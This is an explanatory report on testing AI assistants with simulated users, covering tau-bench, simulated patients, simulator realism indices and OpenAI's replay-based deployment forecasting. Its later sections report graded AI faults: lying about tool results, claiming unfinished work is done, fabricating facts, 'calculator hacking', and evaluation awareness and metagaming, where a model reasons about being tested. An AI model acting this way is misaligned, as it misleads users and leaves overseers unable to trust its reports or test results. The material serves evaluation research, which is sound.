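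Some of tau-bench's errors came from the tasks themselves. Yao and colleagues had revised each customer's instructions after trial runs and run every retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities, but Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and contradictory policies. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, released a version with many corrections. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement reports a score of about 85% for text-based agents with reasoning.

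### Keeping the simulated user to the script

A simulated user can spoil a test by making mistakes that its instructions don't call for. Ana could make the test too easy by mentioning her mother in her first message, or make the reference answer wrong by inventing a second job. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of 40% for the simulated customers in tau-bench's retail tasks, and a critical error rate of 12%.

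A later set of phone-support tasks gives the simulated customer a mock phone. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer runs a function that reads the phone's settings, so it doesn't have to make up an answer. The simulated customer's error rate in these tasks was 16%, with critical errors at 6%. This was lower than in the earlier tasks, though the switch to phone support may explain part of the improvement.

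The mock phone also let Barres and colleagues generate tasks automatically. They wrote code to create each fault, fix it and check the result. For example, one function switches airplane mode on, another switches it off, and a third confirms that the phone has service. They combined faults to produce 2,285 tasks and chose 114 of them. A program confirmed that each task stayed unsolved until the agent or customer had applied every fix.

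Testers can vary the user's manner separately from the problem. Barres and colleagues gave some customers an "easy" persona that was familiar with phones and others a "hard" persona that had little technical knowledge. τ-trait, an extension of tau-bench described in *CAST* (2026), varies the customer's persona and behaviour across 218 tasks, including some in telehealth.

The wording of the simulated user's instructions may affect which system scores higher. *J-tau* (2026) compares two Japanese versions of the benchmark that instruct the simulated user differently. On retail tasks, Kimi-K3 scored 49% in one version and 69% in the other, while gpt-oss-120b scored 76% and 63%. The instructions may not be the only cause, but testers who publish a score should also publish the instructions they used.

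The stopping rule also needs care. Tau-bench ends a conversation when the simulated user sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated user occasionally sent the signal in the same message as its go-ahead. These runs ended before the agent could act, and some passed by accident. A safer rule would let the agent finish its current action before the conversation ends.

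### Running the same scenario again

The same scenario can pass once and fail the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If c of n runs pass, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the assistant passes Ana's scenario in 6 of 8 runs, its success rate is 75%. But only 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so its pass^4 is 21%. Testers then average pass^k over all the tasks.

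In the runs by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 had an average success rate of 79% on retail tasks. It passed 58% of the tasks in all four runs and about 34% in only some of them, which suggests that it could do the latter but not reliably. The 8% that it never passed were either too hard for it or faulty.

Repeated runs also reveal an unstable grader. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran another test of tool use 23 times with the same model and the same 95 tasks, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the model grader, which wrote new grading criteria for every run. They could have measured the grader's share by regrading a fixed set of saved conversations.

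### Invented candidates and real job listings

Testers invent user records for systems that don't hold a conversation. The job site JobStreet has a feature that compares a candidate's profile with a job listing and explains how well they match. In a 2026 trial in a Singapore testing sandbox, the outside testing company AIDX Tech invented candidate profiles. JobStreet's parent company, SEEK, paired them with real public listings and ran the system.

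AIDX had a language model write profiles of fictional candidates, about 30 for each of three sectors: office support, information technology and hospitality. Each profile centered on a specific occupation, and people checked that the profiles were realistic. Using fictional candidates protected real candidates' privacy while keeping the listings as messy as they are on the site.

To test accuracy, AIDX used 100 candidates and 900 reworded versions of their profiles. It had no final database to check, so it split each explanation into claims and checked them against the input. An explanation with four supported claims out of five would score 80%. This method catches an invented qualification, but it could give a perfect score to an explanation that leaves out the one requirement the candidate doesn't meet.

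How candidates are paired with jobs also affects the results. The testers found that the system had trouble with poor matches, but real job seekers choose which listings to open. A test with too many bad matches would make the system look worse than it is in use, and one with too few would hide the problem. The testers also warned that a crash or timeout can look like a deliberate refusal, so a test should record technical failures and refusals separately.

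The trial took 40 working days at AIDX and four at SEEK. Writing the candidate profiles took three of those days, and preparing the test sets took 15.

### Patients who have already diagnosed themselves

Testers can also keep the facts the same and change only how the user behaves. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, did this with 1,273 multiple-choice cases from US medical licensing questions. They tested six models in three conditions:

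- In the static test, the model read the case and chose one of four answers.
- In the standard consultation, GPT-4o mini played a patient who described the case accurately over three rounds of conversation. The model then chose an answer.
- In the biased consultation, the patient was convinced of a wrong answer, which GPT-4o mini had picked in advance as the most plausible of the three. The patient still gave the facts, but stressed those that fitted this belief and played down the rest.

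Zuo and colleagues ran each kind of consultation three times with all 1,273 cases.

| Model | Standard consultation | Biased consultation | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

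Conversation alone made little difference, as every model's static score was within 6 points of its score in the standard consultation. The patient's belief had a much larger effect, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini were about 3 points apart with the standard patient but 18 points apart with the biased one. A buyer would not have seen this wider gap in a static test of the same cases, because it has no patient arguing for a wrong answer.

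A tester could write the patient's belief into a single question. Zuo and colleagues did not include that condition, so their results cannot separate the effect of stating the belief once from the effect of repeating it for three rounds.

In the biased consultations, the models' wrong answers also often matched the patient's own diagnosis, which accounted for 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors and 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the 33% expected if models chose among the three wrong answers at random. That baseline is probably too low, because the patient's diagnosis was chosen for being plausible and the models would sometimes have picked it anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence, because the underlying cases were the same.

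Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects recovered only 2.5 to 5.5 points of the lost accuracy. Passing the finished conversation to o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, helped five of the six models much more, though GPT-4o did slightly worse. When o1-mini ran the whole consultation, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. All these models are old now, so we can infer little about current systems from the sizes of the drops.

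The study measures how models respond to a behaviour its designers invented, not how common that behaviour is among patients. If one in ten patients behaved this way, GPT-4o mini's accuracy would fall from 69.5% to about 67%, and if half did, it would fall to 58.5%. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient was unusually stubborn and used medical terms that few patients would, so the drops may be larger than in ordinary consultations.

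### Actors, recruited people or AI models

The user in a scenario can also be a hired actor or a member of the public.

| Who plays the user | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired actor | Highest, because of training and rehearsal | Fair, since an actor can learn a script | Convincing emotion and speech, but a performance |
| Recruited person | Lower per person, but testers must screen for careless work | Poor, since people word and pace things differently | Natural wording and mistakes, but no real need for help |
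| AI model | Lowest | Best, since testers can reuse the same instructions and settings | Weakest, often too clear and cooperative |

In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about $0.23 per retail conversation for the simulated user and $0.38 for the agent. At that price, testers can run hundreds of scenarios several times each. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people to cover 165 tasks three times, and those people were still playing a role. All of them were in the United States and most spoke English as their first language, so they did not represent every kind of customer.

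Actors make most sense for a few situations where tone matters, such as a resident who is about to lose their home. For broader tests, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems with simulated users first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. The housing office could run 200 scenarios with an AI model and ask residents to play 20 of them. If the assistant did much worse with the residents, the office should not rely on its score from the other 180. (How closely simulated users match real ones is the subject of the next section.)

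## How well simulated users predict real ones

Suppose the housing office's assistant passes 80% of its scenarios when an AI model plays the residents. Researchers have studied how well such scores hold for real users by giving people and simulated users the same tasks and comparing the results. A simulation that overstates the success rate can still be useful if it shows which scenarios cause trouble or which of two assistants is better.

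### Medical advice for people and for simulated patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition on the list.

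Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
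|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions, but their scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find harder. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict people's scores on the ten scenarios from the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 10 points higher, on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for the conditions. With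 only ten scenarios per model, these slopes are imprecise, but none of their margins of error came near 1.

The simulated patients also varied less than real people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, so more runs would have added little.

The chatbots named a relevant condition in only 66–73% of their conversations with people, compared with at least 91% of the time when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, people left necessary details out of their first message, though seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

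Second, people often failed to pick out the right condition after a chatbot had named it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions.

Testers can write an omission into a script, as the housing office did when it had Ana leave out her mother, but only if they think of it in advance. These people left things out without being told to.

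Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may generate better questions and clearer advice, so the 34.5% figure should not be applied to them. The participants only imagined having the symptoms. GPT-4o simulated every patient, and a different simulator might have come closer to the human participants' results.

### People in the role of tau-bench customers

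Zhou and colleagues compared real and simulated users with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people play the customers in tau-bench's 165 tasks, then had 31 AI models play the same customers. The agent passed 63.6% of its runs with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, on the same tasks and with the same automatic check.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", later couldn't identify the order, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three. Across all tasks, its messages differed from people's in several ways:

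| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Include a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change the request or try another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When an agent pulled up the wrong booking, the human user repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating a user, apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. Google Research's *ConvApparel* describes a similar problem, in which simulated users are unusually patient or know far too much about the subject.

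Zhou and colleagues think this cooperative behaviour explains the higher success rates. That is plausible, but they did not test this by changing one behaviour at a time. The gap with real customers could also be wider than the one they measured, because real customers can be careless, and they used a GPT-5 grader to remove conversations in which people had played their part carelessly. In a sample of 51 conversations, the grader rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable.

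An unrealistic simulator can also produce a low success rate. The agent succeeded less often with four models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate people than with actual people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions.

All of these success rates come from tau-bench's automatic check, which often disagreed with these customers' own judgments. Part of the disagreement comes from requests that the policy forbids. When customers reported that the agent had explained such a refusal, the run passed 81% of the time, even though they didn't get what they wanted. People's ratings of the agent's efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were also nearly the same for passed and failed runs.

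An AI model's ratings are not a good substitute for people's. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it scored the agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale for overall performance and 55% for human-likeness. To find out whether residents would use the assistant again, the housing office has to ask them.

### What goes into the User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

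USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The table gives the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators. The last column compares separate groups of people with each other, which gives a realistic upper limit for a simulator's scores.

| Part | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Communication style, such as length and politeness | 45.1 | 87.4 |
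| D2 | How much users reveal, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| D3 | Questions, uncertainty and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| D4 | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE) | The agent's success rate on easier and harder tasks | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Eval | Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| USI | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Each of the first four parts averages the scores for several measures of behaviour. The score for each measure is 200 times the smaller of the simulated and real users' rates, divided by the sum of the two rates. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

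To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measure the gap at each level between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. They then average the absolute gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's ratings and people's, as a percentage of the rating scale.

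More capable models do not necessarily simulate users better. Claude Opus 4 had a USI of 59.2, lower than the 61.8 of Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model.

The index gives all six parts equal weight, which may not suit every tester. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low USI of 61.9, but its ECE was 0.086, almost as good as the 0.081 between groups of people. A tester who only needs a realistic success rate might reasonably choose it over a simulator with a higher index. The behaviour scores compare averages over many conversations, so a simulator could match people's average politeness even if some of its customers were effusive and the rest curt.

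Instructing a simulated user to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with people's 6%, and the USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one small trial, so other instructions may work better.

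### Which people the simulated user resembles

Zhou and colleagues recruited people only in the United States. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also recruited people in India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each of tau-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%.

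With people in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%. The difference was only 5 points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, and 39.0% on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. The average gap across difficulty levels, calculated much like ECE above, was 15.1 points.

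Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. The agent can fail a task five times in a row by bad luck, so it might have succeeded a few times in another five runs with simulated customers. Luck is a weaker explanation for the 21-point gap on the moderately difficult tasks, though there were only three such tasks.

The simulation also fitted some groups better than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

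| Participants | Average gap from simulation (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The researchers could not separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because all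 the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black.

A tester who used only the standard simulated customer would have seen a single score and missed this difference. Adjusting the simulator narrowed the gap for some groups and widened it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be less polite, the average gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using a Kenyan name and city increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

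An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the users. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customers and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A buyer comparing scores from two vendors could easily mistake a gap like this for a difference in agent quality.

Simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the first group but only about 24% of the second. In the conversations with people, the customer was usually at fault, for instance because they misunderstood the task or did only part of it. Having the agent confirm the details with customers might prevent some of those failures, but a developer who saw only simulated conversations would have less reason to add that step.

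### Simulated patients and discharge summaries

Telling a model what kind of person to play may introduce stereotypes. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, had 99 people each read three of four hospital discharge summaries and answer ten multiple-choice questions about each. Four models answered the same questions while playing patients of various ages, ethnicities and levels of education. The models did not hold conversations, so the study tests only whether they can answer questions as such patients would.

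The models' answers were closer to people's on factual questions, such as whether the reader knew the diagnosis, than on questions about how clear or difficult the summary was. Even on the factual questions, the models were too confident. For three of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could identify details such as the diagnosis, while 54–87% of people answered that the summary did not provide them.

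When Sonnet 4.5 simulated less educated patients, it rated the summaries as less clear than people without a college degree did. For three of the four summaries, those people most often chose the most positive answer about clarity. A hospital that relied on this simulation could therefore overestimate what patients find in a summary but underestimate how sure they are that they have understood it.

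The models had to answer with a single letter, which may have made them less likely to express doubt. There were only two questions about clarity and difficulty, and the readers were online volunteers, not patients who had just left hospital. The errors may differ in a real ward.

### Ranking systems instead of predicting their scores

Simulated users do better when the aim is to compare systems. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people held 909 conversations with nine AI models. They asked for help with a math problem or a document, then rated the model from 1 to 10. GPT-4o later played the same users, and a model grader rated the new conversations.

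Dou and colleagues grouped the ratings by model and by problem difficulty or document type, which gave 27 averages for each kind of task. They compared how simulated and real users' averages were ordered using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With basic instructions for the simulated users, the correlation was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for documents. When each simulated user also had a profile of a real user's habits and preferences, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70. Each simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a person.

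Some of the remaining disagreement came from the grader. When it rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for math and 0.89 for documents, so even perfect simulated users would probably not have produced a correlation of 1.

The profiles are a bigger limitation. Dou and colleagues extracted them from the conversations of the same people whose ratings they wanted to predict. A developer with a new product has no such conversations, and profiles from other people might work less well. The housing office could try building profiles from last year's letters. On the document tasks, people also rated most of the models similarly, except two weak ones. Part of the 0.70 may therefore come from spotting those two, which is easier than choosing between two good assistants.

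These results are consistent with the larger errors that Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues found. In each of those studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither study could show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. A simulator that adds 14 points to every agent's score still ranks them correctly. The ranking could be wrong if one agent handles terse customers worse than its rivals do, because a talkative simulator would raise that agent's score more than theirs.

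Testers can look for this problem by using several simulators. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training had made no clear difference. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%.

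The assistant trained with the role-playing model had improved its scores when tested with that model, but its scores dropped sharply when it talked to the fine-tuned simulator. The other assistant did well with simulators that were not used in its training. Testing both assistants with several simulators would therefore have identified the weaker one before anyone used it.

Such a test needs different kinds of simulators, since several role-playing models may all be too polite. The best kind may also depend on the task. Fine-tuned simulators did poorly on tau-bench, where they had to follow detailed instructions, but Suh and colleagues studied open-ended chat, which is less scripted.

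Even a comparison that uses a single simulator can mislead, according to *The Illusion of Intervention*, because changing the test may unintentionally change the kind of user the model plays. For example, if the housing office tried a version of its assistant that wrote longer replies, the model might start playing a more patient resident. The new version could then score higher even if it was no better for real residents.

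### Checking a simulation with people

When people repeat a smaller set of the simulated tasks, as in Zhou and colleagues' recommended two-stage design, testers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold. If testers use human conversations to improve the simulator, they should check it against other human conversations, or it may look more realistic than it is.

The second stage can also correct the pass rate estimated in the first. Suppose the housing office runs 200 scenarios with simulated residents and the assistant passes 80%. Real residents then play 20 of those scenarios, and the assistant passes 68% of its runs with them, compared with 82% of its runs with simulated residents on the same 20. The office could subtract this 14-point gap from 80% and estimate that the assistant would pass about 66% of all 200 scenarios with real residents.

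With only one resident per scenario, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 20 points, too wide to establish a 14-point gap. If five residents played each scenario, the margin would be about 9 points, or 12 if results on the same scenario had a correlation of 0.2.

The correction also assumes that the 20 scenarios are typical of the other 180, so the office should choose them at random within each topic and level of difficulty. It should also recruit enough second-language writers to estimate their gap separately, since a correction based on fluent writers could be far too small for them. If the office is choosing between two assistants, residents need to try both, because one may lose 5 points with real people and the other 20.

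## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A developer whose product is already in use has messages from real users, so it doesn't need another AI model to imitate them. In a replay test, testers take the opening of a past conversation, remove the old model's reply and have a new model write another.

Suppose a real resident, like the simulated Ana, mentioned her mother only when the housing office's current assistant asked who else lived in the home. The office could give a new model the conversation up to that answer and have it write the next reply. This would show how the new model handles a real resident's wording, but only for one reply, because everything the resident wrote later was a response to the old assistant. To test whether the new model would also ask who else lived in the home, the office would have to cut the conversation after the resident's first message,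 before the old assistant asked.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its replay test Deployment Simulation and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Testers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
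2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Testers write a grading prompt for each fault, old or new, and then stop changing it. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and testers compare the rates with the forecasts.

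Freezing the graders matters because a fault could otherwise seem to become more common after release only because the grader had become stricter.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts may not hold for those. A housing office that also left out conversations with attached files would miss every conversation in which a resident attached a payslip.

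OpenAI used GPT-5 to check replies for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern content or conduct that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, and five of those relate to accuracy. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
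| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
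| Calculator hacking | Uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method doesn't supply reference answers, so these rates don't measure how often the model's answers are wrong. The grader for fabricated facts checks whether a model's reply conflicts with its reasoning. If the housing assistant misread a rule and told a resident that the deadline was 60 days instead of 30, its reply would match its reasoning, and the grader would miss the error. A system could therefore often be wrong even if all five faults were rare.

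The housing office could avoid this problem by having caseworkers write reference answers for a few hundred replayed questions and grading the new model's replies against them. This would be an ordinary accuracy test with real questions. A few hundred conversations would be enough to measure an error rate of 8%, but not the rates of the faults in OpenAI's list. Even if the office replayed 5,000 conversations and found no cases of a fault, it could conclude only that the fault's rate was below about 60 in 100,000. In GPT-5.4, 14 of the 20 faults were rarer than that.

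### How well the forecasts held up

OpenAI compared the replay forecasts with two simpler ones. One was based on the difficult prompts it already used in its release reports, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content and none of the faults in the table. The other forecast assumed that each fault would be as common as in the previous model.

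Replay was much better than difficult prompts at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Over three releases, one of the nine kinds of content changed in frequency by at least 1.5 times in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by difficult prompts were about extremism. No model had given an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so the results showed no change in either direction. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and difficult prompts in 16. Across all 20 faults, including those related to accuracy, replay got the direction right for 84% of the larger changes.

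Thirteen cases is a small sample, and they all come from the same nine kinds of content. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that developers who want to know whether a fault is becoming more or less common should replay ordinary conversations as well as collect difficult ones.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the actual ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a fault's true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. Across 60 pairs, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of absolute differences.

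That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts the common ones above the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

OpenAI's own comparison also showed no overall gain from replay over assuming that fault rates would stay the same. OpenAI scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of faults. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average. In the table, assuming no change gives the closer figure for four of the five faults. The exception is lying about tools, where replay forecast the jump from 65 to 207 almost exactly.

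The average depends heavily on a few common faults, and replay would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been excluded. When OpenAI registered its plan, it entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, replay had a small lead that could have been chance, and correcting it put replay behind. The result is therefore only weak evidence against replay.

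Replay was more accurate than assuming unchanged rates for 8 of the 11 faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and OpenAI argues that these are the faults a developer most needs to forecast. But this comparison favours replay because it includes only faults for which "no change" was wrong, and a developer doesn't know before release which faults those will be.

OpenAI registered a set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted these to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The March forecasts did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same, and their advantage over forecasts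 based on difficult prompts could have been due to chance.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The study acknowledges that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Calculator hacking was also the method's best result in the search for new faults. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's automated audit found it in a later simulation of that model's release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations after release found no new kind of fault. This is encouraging, but the audit has found only one new kind of fault, and a fairly common one. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing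 in a million replays, so developers still need difficult prompts to look for rare and serious failures.

### Separating two sources of error

A replay forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, for instance if a search tool returns different results. It can also be wrong because people's conversations with the old model differ from those they will have with the new one. OpenAI separated these errors after release, when it had real GPT-5.4 conversations to work with:

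- To measure the error from the environment, it had GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own conversations and compared the fault rates with those in its real replies. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any difference came from the simulation.
- To measure the error from sampling older conversations, it compared two sets of simulated GPT-5.4 replies, one to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations and one to openings from GPT-5.4's.

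Suppose a fault occurs in 30 of every 100,000 real replies from the new model. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, and replaying the old model's gives 15. The simulated environment cuts the estimate to a third of the true rate, but using the older conversations raises it by half, so the forecast of 15 is half the true rate. Because the two errors partly cancel, a tester who saw only the final error would underestimate how unrealistic the simulation was.

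Differences between the simulation and the live product caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch it has since fixed. If that is right, later forecasts should be better, but only another comparison after release can confirm it.

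Using more recent conversations might reduce the sampling error. For a typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those periods, so users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation.

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model can take actions. If the housing assistant can save draft applications, the office can't let an unreleased model change residents' real records, and those records may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI handled this for coding agents by having another model imitate the tools. It gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

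To test how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated endings and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. A different judge might still notice differences, but the rates of misbehaviour were also similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own past work. The study used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own employees, who may not use coding agents the way customers do.

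### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results a poor guide to real use. Replayed conversations should reduce it because they contain real people's messages, whereas scenarios written for testing are often recognizable as tests.

OpenAI checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read whole conversations and classified each as real use or a test. A second monitor searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The third looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how people are overseeing or grading the model.

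| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the rate in real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the rate in real use | 0.84–76.0% |

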